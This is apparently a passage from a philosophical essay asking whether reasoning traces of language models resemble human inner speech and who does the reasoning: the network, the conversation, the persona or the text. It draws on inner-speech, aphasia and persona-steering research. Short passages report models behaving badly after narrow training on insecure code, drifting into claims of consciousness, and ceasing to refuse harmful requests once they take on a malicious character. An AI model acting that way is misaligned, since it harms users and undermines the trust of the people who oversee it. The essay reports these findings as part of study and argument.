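Researchers can study what people use inner speech for by blocking it, usually by making them repeat a word aloud. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, describe experiments in which people had to alternate between adding and subtracting. Blocking inner speech made them worse at this if they had to remember which operation came next, but not if a colour or symbol showed it. They did arithmetic in both cases, so the difficulty was in remembering the order, for which they seem to have used words as reminders.

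Inner speech may also help people control their impulses. According to *Automation Inner Speech as an Anthropomorphic Feature Affecting Human Trust*, Tullett and Inzlicht found that blocking inner speech led to more impulsive responses in a task where people had to react to some signals and ignore others. Both findings suggest that people use inner speech to control what they do, but neither shows that they draw conclusions in words.

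### People who report little inner speech

Nedergaard and Lupyan compared people who differ in how much they talk to themselves. They recruited 47 people with high scores for inner speech and 46 with low scores from a pool of 1,037 who had filled in a questionnaire.

| Task | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling five dissimilar words in order | 4.19 words | 3.69 words |
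| Recognizing rhymes with similar spellings, such as "bone" and "cone", from pictures | 92.0% | 84.5% |
| Recognizing rhymes with different spellings, such as "drawer" and "door", from pictures | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Alternating between adding and subtracting without a cue | 94.6% | 93.2% |

Inner speech predicted performance on the memory and rhyming tasks but had no detectable effect on alternating between two types of task. The differences in memory and rhyming performance disappeared among participants who reported talking aloud during the task, although they had chosen for themselves whether to do so. Nedergaard suggested that people without an inner voice may have learned other strategies for alternating (University of Copenhagen, 2024). Some participants had tapped with the index finger for one type of task and the middle finger for the other.

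This would also explain why blocking inner speech disrupts a task that people with little inner speech can do. People who tap instead of using words don't need inner speech for the task, so only those who rely on it do worse when they suddenly lose it. But the study was too small to detect slight differences, and its tasks didn't include a long argument, where words might matter more. It also doesn't show that anyone has no inner speech at all, as *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?* points out.

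### Reasoning after losing language

People who lose their language through brain damage provide a stricter test. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review studies of people with severe aphasia, which impairs their use of both words and grammar. Some of them can still solve mathematical problems, reason logically and work out what another person believes. The New York Times (2024) gives the example of people with aphasia who see 123 followed by 321 and recognize that 654 should follow 456.

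Brain scans of healthy people support this. The areas that respond to word meanings and grammar are largely inactive while people do mathematics, solve logic problems or read computer code. Some people have impaired reasoning despite good language.

This is strong evidence that people can reason without language. It is less decisive about repeating a number to oneself, because Fedorenko and colleagues locate the planning of speech sounds in a separate area. A person might use that area to rehearse "six" with little activity in her language areas. But on Munroe's account, she must later interpret the sound as a number, which should activate her language areas. Fedorenko and colleagues report little activity in these areas even during demanding memory tasks.

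A person who can't speak may still have inner speech. Most participants in a pilot study, *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*, said they used it often. This is less of a problem for the studies in the review, because the researchers tested whether patients had lost language itself or only the ability to hear or produce it. Many of these patients had also learned to reason before they lost language, and language may have helped them learn. Fedorenko and colleagues answer that deaf children who grow up with little or no language still learn mathematics and build causal explanations, though some kinds of reasoning develop late.

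A person who could reason without words may still be reasoning in words when she uses them, just as someone who could walk to work but cycles is still cycling. The aphasia studies therefore count against the view that all thought takes place in language, but Frankish doesn't hold that view.

### What language models suggest about language

Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, uses language models as evidence in the dispute about human thought. He argues that only AI systems trained extensively on language reason well across many subjects, such as physics, numbers and people's aims. Systems without this training may excel at a board game or at recognizing faces, but their abilities are narrow.

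He attributes this to how much detail language leaves out. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes up about 200 bits, while a poor-quality 15-second video of the theft takes up about 12 million. Predicting the next word is also much easier than predicting the next frame, because there are far fewer possibilities.

Rothschild says that a video-prediction system could refute his claim about AI if it reasoned well about causes, people and numbers without any training on language. He is more cautious about humans, because models learn from far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime, and infants can recognize objects and causes before they can talk. He concludes only that learning a language could transform a mind by making some inferences easier. This is compatible with the aphasia studies, since language could make reasoning easier without being necessary for it.

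Rothschild's explanation is that text is compact, but models may also reason well because they have learned from the many arguments in text that people have already worked out. A video of a theft contains no such arguments. The two explanations are hard to separate because, as Rothschild notes, a model can't learn a language without also learning a great deal of what people have said in it.

Even if he is right, his argument doesn't show that a trace is thinking. His argument is about training on language, and a model that answers immediately has had the same training. He also counts any system that produces good conclusions as reasoning, whatever its mental states. His argument would still hold if the model did all its inferring in forward passes and the written steps were only reports of the results.

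### What each account predicts about a trace

The accounts of inner speech make different predictions about a line such as "17 × 20 = 340".

| Account | What the line would be | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Vygotsky | Talk learned from others that the model now uses for itself | If no reader has to follow it, the line becomes shorter but still helps |
| Carruthers in 2002 | A result shared with the rest of the system | Writing helps most when a problem combines different kinds of information |
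| Munroe | A stored number that a later pass interprets | Changing 340 changes the answer, but another way of storing it would work too |
| Frankish | A commitment to 340 | The model keeps using 340 until it has reason to withdraw it |
| Carruthers in 2009, and Jackendoff | An expression of a result the model already has | The result appears in the activations first, and changing the line doesn't change the answer |

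Reasoning traces fit Vygotsky's prediction only in part. Training that rewards only the answer can make them hard to read, but reasoning models still write at great length. A person loses little by shortening her inner speech, because she already knows what she is thinking about, but a model that writes fewer tokens gets fewer forward passes to work out its answer.

Carruthers's early account is somewhat less convincing because later passes can use cached results that the model never wrote down. For example, DeepSeek V3 could combine two facts over a row of dots, though the dots helped only slightly.

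Frankish's account of the party fits how language models work well. The forward passes would correspond to the automatic processes, and each written line would set up a smaller problem for the next pass. It is less clear that the lines are commitments. Qwen3-14B usually continued from a wrong arrangement of boxes without withdrawing it. This looks more like Munroe's stored number than a commitment. Reasoning models that correct their own errors come closer to what Frankish describes.

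The first half of the last prediction doesn't distinguish between the accounts. Unless the model draws a number at random, it has to favour 340 before writing it, just as a speaker usually has something in mind before she says it. Finding 340 in the activations first is therefore compatible with later passes using the written number. The second half is a better test, and experiments that edit written steps suggest that the result varies with the model and the task.

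### How a trace differs from inner speech

Inner speech is a poor way to store information. According to the psychologist Alan Baddeley's theory of working memory, a person can keep a short list of words or numbers in mind only by repeating it. A model can refer back to thousands of written tokens, so in this respect its written reasoning is more like notes on paper.

A model's written reasoning is less private than inner speech. A person knows about her own inner speech in a way that nobody else does. But a company's staff can read a model's raw reasoning and change a line before the model continues, even when the company hides that text from users.

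Inner speech and written machine reasoning can look alike when they are brief. "Therefore 408" omits what 408 is the answer to, much as "Coming", said of a bus, omits the bus. But people also write like this for each other when the subject is obvious, so brevity doesn't show that a model is writing for itself. Inner speech also varies, from full sentences with a tone and accent to forms with hardly any sound, according to *Inner Speech* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

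People have more ways to direct their thinking than a model that can only write text. Someone tracking the cups can picture them instead of naming them, or move real cups around on a table. The model can do neither, so it may need words for a problem that a person with aphasia could solve without them. The finding that people can reason without words therefore doesn't show that a model's words play no part in its reasoning.

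### What the analogy can establish

If Frankish is right that some sentences in inner speech are steps in a person's thinking, there would be a strong case that a written line playing the same part is a step in the model's thinking. Jackendoff holds that the sentences are never the thinking, and if so, the analogy suggests looking for inference in the forward passes. Munroe's argument implies that a line could be essential to the reasoning without being part of it, like the number in a calculator's register.

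Someone who argues from inner speech to traces therefore has to defend one of these accounts first, and the experiments on people don't show which is right. Blocking inner speech makes some tasks harder, but Frankish can say that this interrupts a person's thinking, while Jackendoff can say that it takes away her reminders. Both can accept the aphasia studies, which show that people can think without words.

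Even if philosophers settled the dispute about human inner speech, a question about models would remain. Suppose they agreed that silent sentences are thinking because they commit a person to reasoning in a certain way. An experimenter would then have to find out whether writing 340 commits the model to anything, using the same tests of reliance and correction that would show whether it believes the line. It wouldn't matter whether the trace sounded like an inner monologue or whether a company hid it from users. If the model passed, those results would be the evidence that it reasons in writing, and the experimenter would no longer need the analogy with inner speech.

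## Who does the reasoning: the model, the persona or the text

To find out whether writing 340 commits a model to anything, we need to know what "the model" refers to. It could be the trained network, which answers thousands of people at once, or that network's activity in a single conversation, or the helpful character who seems to be speaking. Person-level inference needs one subject that holds the premises, draws the conclusion and can take it back. Similarly, Rousse's *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness* describes reflective self-consciousness as including a unified standpoint from which a subject takes a stand and revises it in light of reasons.

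Gottlieb and colleagues argue that a user can't give a model new reasons. Their argument depends on whether "LLM" means an underlying model, such as GPT-5, or its many running instances, though they hope this distinction doesn't matter. The argument is much weaker if the LLM is the network's activity in one conversation and not the network itself.

### Five candidates

| Candidate | What it retains between steps | What could hold it to a conclusion |
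|---|---|---|
| The trained network | Its weights, which don't change | Nothing a user writes, since no conversation alters it |
| One running conversation | The text so far and the cached keys and values | A user's objection to an earlier line |
| The persona | Traits and values, plus whatever the conversation carries forward | A character that includes admitting mistakes |
| The text | Every written word, but no unwritten results | Nothing, because a text can't reply |
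| The network together with its text | Weights, cache and text, with the text as part of its memory | An objection, or a conflict between two of its lines |

A running conversation is the network's processing of one exchange, whichever machines carry it out. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains that the machines are poor candidates because one chip can process many conversations at once, and successive replies in one conversation may come from servers in different states. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* relays the philosopher David Chalmers's comparison of a running conversation to an online shopping cart, which remains one cart although computers around the world take turns running it.

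The last candidate differs from a running conversation in that the text is part of the reasoner, not something the reasoner reads. If an experimenter changes 340 to 350 in the text, she tampers with the reasoner's memory if the text is part of it, but only misinforms the reasoner if the text is something it reads.

The trained network is a poor candidate for the reasoner because it can't combine premises from separate conversations. Suppose one user writes that if the museum is shut, the tour is off, and another user writes in a separate conversation that the museum is shut. Without shared memory, neither conversation contains both of the premises needed to conclude that the tour is off. If the network were the reasoner, it would have accepted both premises but have no way to combine them.

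Asking the system about itself doesn't settle what is doing the reasoning. When Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, told a Claude model that he was having a similar conversation with it in another window, it described the two as parallel versions of the same underlying patterns. A model could have learned to write that from discussions of language models, whether or not it is true.

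### Whether a conversation holds together

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He uses the prefix to leave open whether these are beliefs and desires in the full sense. He identifies the quasi-agents with what he calls threads, virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. On his view, a thread can continue even if a different model takes over, as long as the new model receives the conversation so far.

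The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that the lasting partner we seem to talk to when we use a language model is an illusion. He argues that only the transcript and the weights connect one step of the model to the next, and that this is too little to make a lasting partner, whereas a person's memories, beliefs and character persist from moment to moment.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that the cache carries much more than the transcript. They calculate that in Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions. The number alone shows little, since the links might carry nothing like a belief. Their example from Anthropic's research is better evidence. Asked to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The network represented "rabbit" before it began the second line, and that representation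 influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

The transcript and the weights together determine the cache, so Birch could answer that he has left nothing out. But the cache holds states that later passes use, and a plan for the end of a line is the kind of thing he says is missing. The objection based on the cache therefore succeeds against Birch, though it doesn't show that these states are beliefs.

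### Role play

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, distinguishes a bare model from the system built around it. A bare model continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire". It does the same thing both times, though only the first answer is a fact. He concludes that it is a category mistake to attribute beliefs to a bare model but not to the whole system, though he thinks a simple question-answering system has none.

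His further claim that the model's internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to truth now looks too strong. Beckmann and Butlin cite a 2026 study by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues, who found a direction in a model's activations that encodes whether the model represents a claim as true. What the model represents as true also changes with the character it is playing.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares the system to an improvising actor playing a character. It holds that the underlying simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, and that the character has them only within the performance. If so, "Therefore 408" is like a line in a play, and the character infers only as Hamlet does, within the fiction.

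They support this with the game of twenty questions. Like the models asked to choose secretly from ten options, a model playing this game doesn't settle on an object until it has to name one. They think it likewise keeps a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and never settles on one.

This example gives less support to the role-play view of a reasoning trace. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a system could record its object in a hidden monologue, and a trace can serve as one. Once the model has written 340, later passes read that number instead of a range of numbers. Shanahan and colleagues also focus on models before fine-tuning, and accept that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down afterwards.

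### How training selects a character

Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Chris Olah of Anthropic described fine-tuning in 2026 as a way of selecting a character, in an account that Beckmann and Butlin summarize. In their account, a model learns a wide range of characters because predicting human writing requires it to portray many kinds of people. Fine-tuning then makes one of them, the helpful assistant, much more likely but doesn't remove the others.

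To test how such characters differ inside a model, Christina Lu and colleagues had three open models each play 275 roles and compared the activations. The activations differed mainly by how close the role was to the usual assistant, with roles like teacher and librarian near it and roles like ghost and demon far from it. In one conversation about its own experience, Qwen 3 32B drifted away from the assistant and began to claim that it was conscious. When the researchers limited that drift in the activations, the claims stopped.

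Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. In a related finding from 2025, researchers at OpenAI traced much of this effect to a "toxic persona" direction in the model's activations. Strengthening that direction produced bad behaviour, and weakening it suppressed the behaviour.

Beckmann and Butlin then studied how a persona lasts through a conversation. In the conversation they used, Qwen 3 32B had begun describing itself as a "ghost in the machine". They edited the cached states at the positions of the model's earlier replies, without changing the text, and asked it who it was. Over ten trials each, the unedited model always gave the ghost answer and the edited model always called itself a language model. This was a small experiment on one model, but it suggests that the cached states help sustain the persona.

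They take seriously the idea that each persona is a separate mind, either within one conversation or across all the conversations in which it appears. A persona that spans conversations has the same problem as the trained network, because it can't combine a premise from one conversation with a premise from another. If a persona exists only within a conversation, a change of character halfway through would create a new reasoner that already had access to the old one's premises.

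It seems simpler to treat the persona as a personality. Beckmann and Butlin discuss Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his head. People said he was "no longer Gage", but we usually think of him as the same man. Similarly, a persona can affect how carefully a conversation proceeds and whether mistakes are admitted, without being a separate reasoner.

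### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a mind can include things outside the head. Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers think Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

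Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, and trusts what he finds in it. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it, though Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether belief requires this. A trace is always available while the model writes, but the model shouldn't rely on every line, because the trace still contains abandoned steps that Otto would cross out.

The example also starts with someone who already has a mind. Otto can think without his notebook, and the notebook only adds to what he believes. The program that lists the Catalan numbers also reads its own output, but that doesn't make it a thinker. The extended-mind argument could therefore support counting a trace as part of a reasoner's memory, but it can't show that there is a reasoner.

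### Taking ordinary talk literally

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. As Millière and Buckner explain, the argument starts from our everyday practice of saying that ChatGPT answers questions. We reliably identify such acts in people, so we have a good initial reason to trust our judgment about ChatGPT too. Answering makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions, so a reason to think ChatGPT answers questions is also a reason to think it has beliefs and intentions.

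Even if this is right, it leaves open which candidate has the beliefs. People say "ChatGPT changed its mind" about one conversation and "ChatGPT is bad at chess" about all of them. They also say "Holmes deduced that the gardener did it" without believing that Holmes exists. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) treats conversation with chatbots as make-believe too. Cappelen and Dever therefore need a reason to take what we say about ChatGPT literally but not what we say about Holmes.

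### Four cases

The candidates give different answers about who reasons in the following cases.

| If the reasoner is | A model writes a story about Holmes | A person starts the trace | A second model takes over | Another model summarizes the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained network | The network, as author | The network, in its half | Two networks | The network that wrote the trace |
| One running conversation | The conversation, as author | The conversation, using a premise someone gave it | Two reasoners, or one if threads count | The conversation that produced the trace |
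| The persona | The assistant, as author | The assistant, in its half | One character, if both models play it | The assistant, though it didn't write the summary |
| The text | Holmes's argument is itself reasoning | One continuous piece of reasoning | One continuous piece of reasoning | The trace and the summary, separately |
| The network together with its text | The whole system, as author | The system, if it can adopt another person's notes | Two systems that share a notebook | The original system |

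Suppose a model writes a story in which Holmes finds red clay on the gardener's boots, knows that the only red clay is under the broken window, and concludes that the gardener broke in. If an experimenter edits the story so that the clay is on the cook's boots, the model may have Holmes accuse the cook instead. Holmes's conclusion then depends on the written clues, just as 408 can depend on 340. If the text did the reasoning, the story would contain an inference as real as any in a trace, which is hard to accept.

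The author may still infer whom Holmes should accuse by working out what the clues show in the story, without believing that any of it happened. But if she picks the gardener first and adds the clay as a clue afterwards, she doesn't infer the culprit from the clay. The Holmes example favours the view that the running conversation, or the assistant as author, does the reasoning, rather than Holmes or the text.

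Suppose a person writes "17 × 24. 17 × 20 = 340" at the start of the model's reply, and the model adds "17 × 4 = 68. Therefore 408." The person worked out 340, and the model seems to have inferred 408 partly from a premise she gave it. But Beckmann and Butlin point out that a network goes through essentially the same computations when it reads a text as when it writes it. The main difference is that the program takes each token from the existing text instead of sampling one. So the network still predicts what should follow "17 × 20 =" before it processes the person's answer.

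If the person had written exactly what the model would have written, the cache would be almost identical, and nothing in the conversation would show who wrote the line. Our intuition that the person inferred 340 therefore depends on the line's history, while how readily the model uses or defends that number depends on the model's current state. In Tsui's experiments, models corrected planted errors less often in their own replies than in a user's message, so where a line appears can affect how a model treats it.

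Intuitions conflict more sharply when a second model takes over. It can't use the first model's cache, so it has to process the text from the beginning. If the switch came after "His hunger", the new model might plan a different rhyme and write "His hunger grew into a lifelong habit". If it came after "17 × 4 = 68", the new model would have to work out for itself that it should add the products.

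Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds, while Chalmers would count one thread. Two reasoners seems right if we are asking who drew the conclusion, as when a mathematician finishes a colleague's half-written proof. But one thread is more natural when we ask who has to answer objections, because the user has been dealing with a single assistant and can fairly ask it to defend or withdraw a line from before the switch.

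When the user sees a summary of the reasoning, the reasoner may not have written it. Suppose another model reads the specimen and writes, "I split 24 into 20 and 4, multiplied each by 17 and added the results." The summarizer added the unwritten premise that 24 is 20 + 4, as any reader might, but "I" suggests that the first model used it. If the first model didn't, the summary is wrong about its reasoning.

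This case suggests that the reasoner is the conversation that produced the answer, not the text. It is also awkward for Cappelen and Dever, because a user who says "it split 24 into 20 and 4" is relying on another model's words. We can handle this the way we ordinarily attribute arguments to people. We attribute an argument to a minister even when her press officer wrote it, but we withdraw the attribution if she never held the view.

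### Whether guiding action makes the difference

The assistant might differ from Holmes because its conclusions guide what the system does. If the assistant concludes from a timetable that the 9:15 train is cancelled, the system may book another train, whereas the same deduction by Holmes changes no real booking. Shanahan and colleagues accept that once role-played actions have real effects, the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot". A user who sends money to a fraudulent account loses it even if the system was only playing a part.

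Research on shallow and deep roles gives this proposal some support. Beckmann and Butlin report that playing a historical figure such as Darwin leaves most of a model's representations of truth unchanged, whereas training that produces a broadly malicious character changes them more widely. An assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model that has taken on the character more deeply does not. So whether a character controls the system's behaviour is partly a matter of degree, and researchers can measure it.

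But the proposal also applies to characters other than the assistant. Suppose a bank tells a model to investigate payments as Sherlock Holmes, and a program freezes whichever account Holmes names. Holmes's conclusions then guide real actions, so if doing that makes the assistant a reasoner, it makes Holmes one too. It is more natural to say that the system has reached a conclusion under the name Holmes, just as a doctor who treats patients in a clown costume still makes the diagnosis.

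The system is also answering a user's request when it writes a story, so we need to distinguish what it presents as true from what it attributes to a character. It doesn't assert that the gardener in the story broke in, but it does present the accusation at the bank as true, because there it is answering a real question, whatever name appears beside the answer.

Guiding action isn't enough for inference either, since the total on a shop's till determines what a shopper pays, but the till infers nothing. It also matters what happens when someone challenges the conclusion. If a customer accused over a suspicious payment shows that it was her rent, the network's weights and the text of the accusation stay the same. The running conversation can incorporate the new evidence and end up clearing her, whether the reply is written as Holmes or as the assistant.
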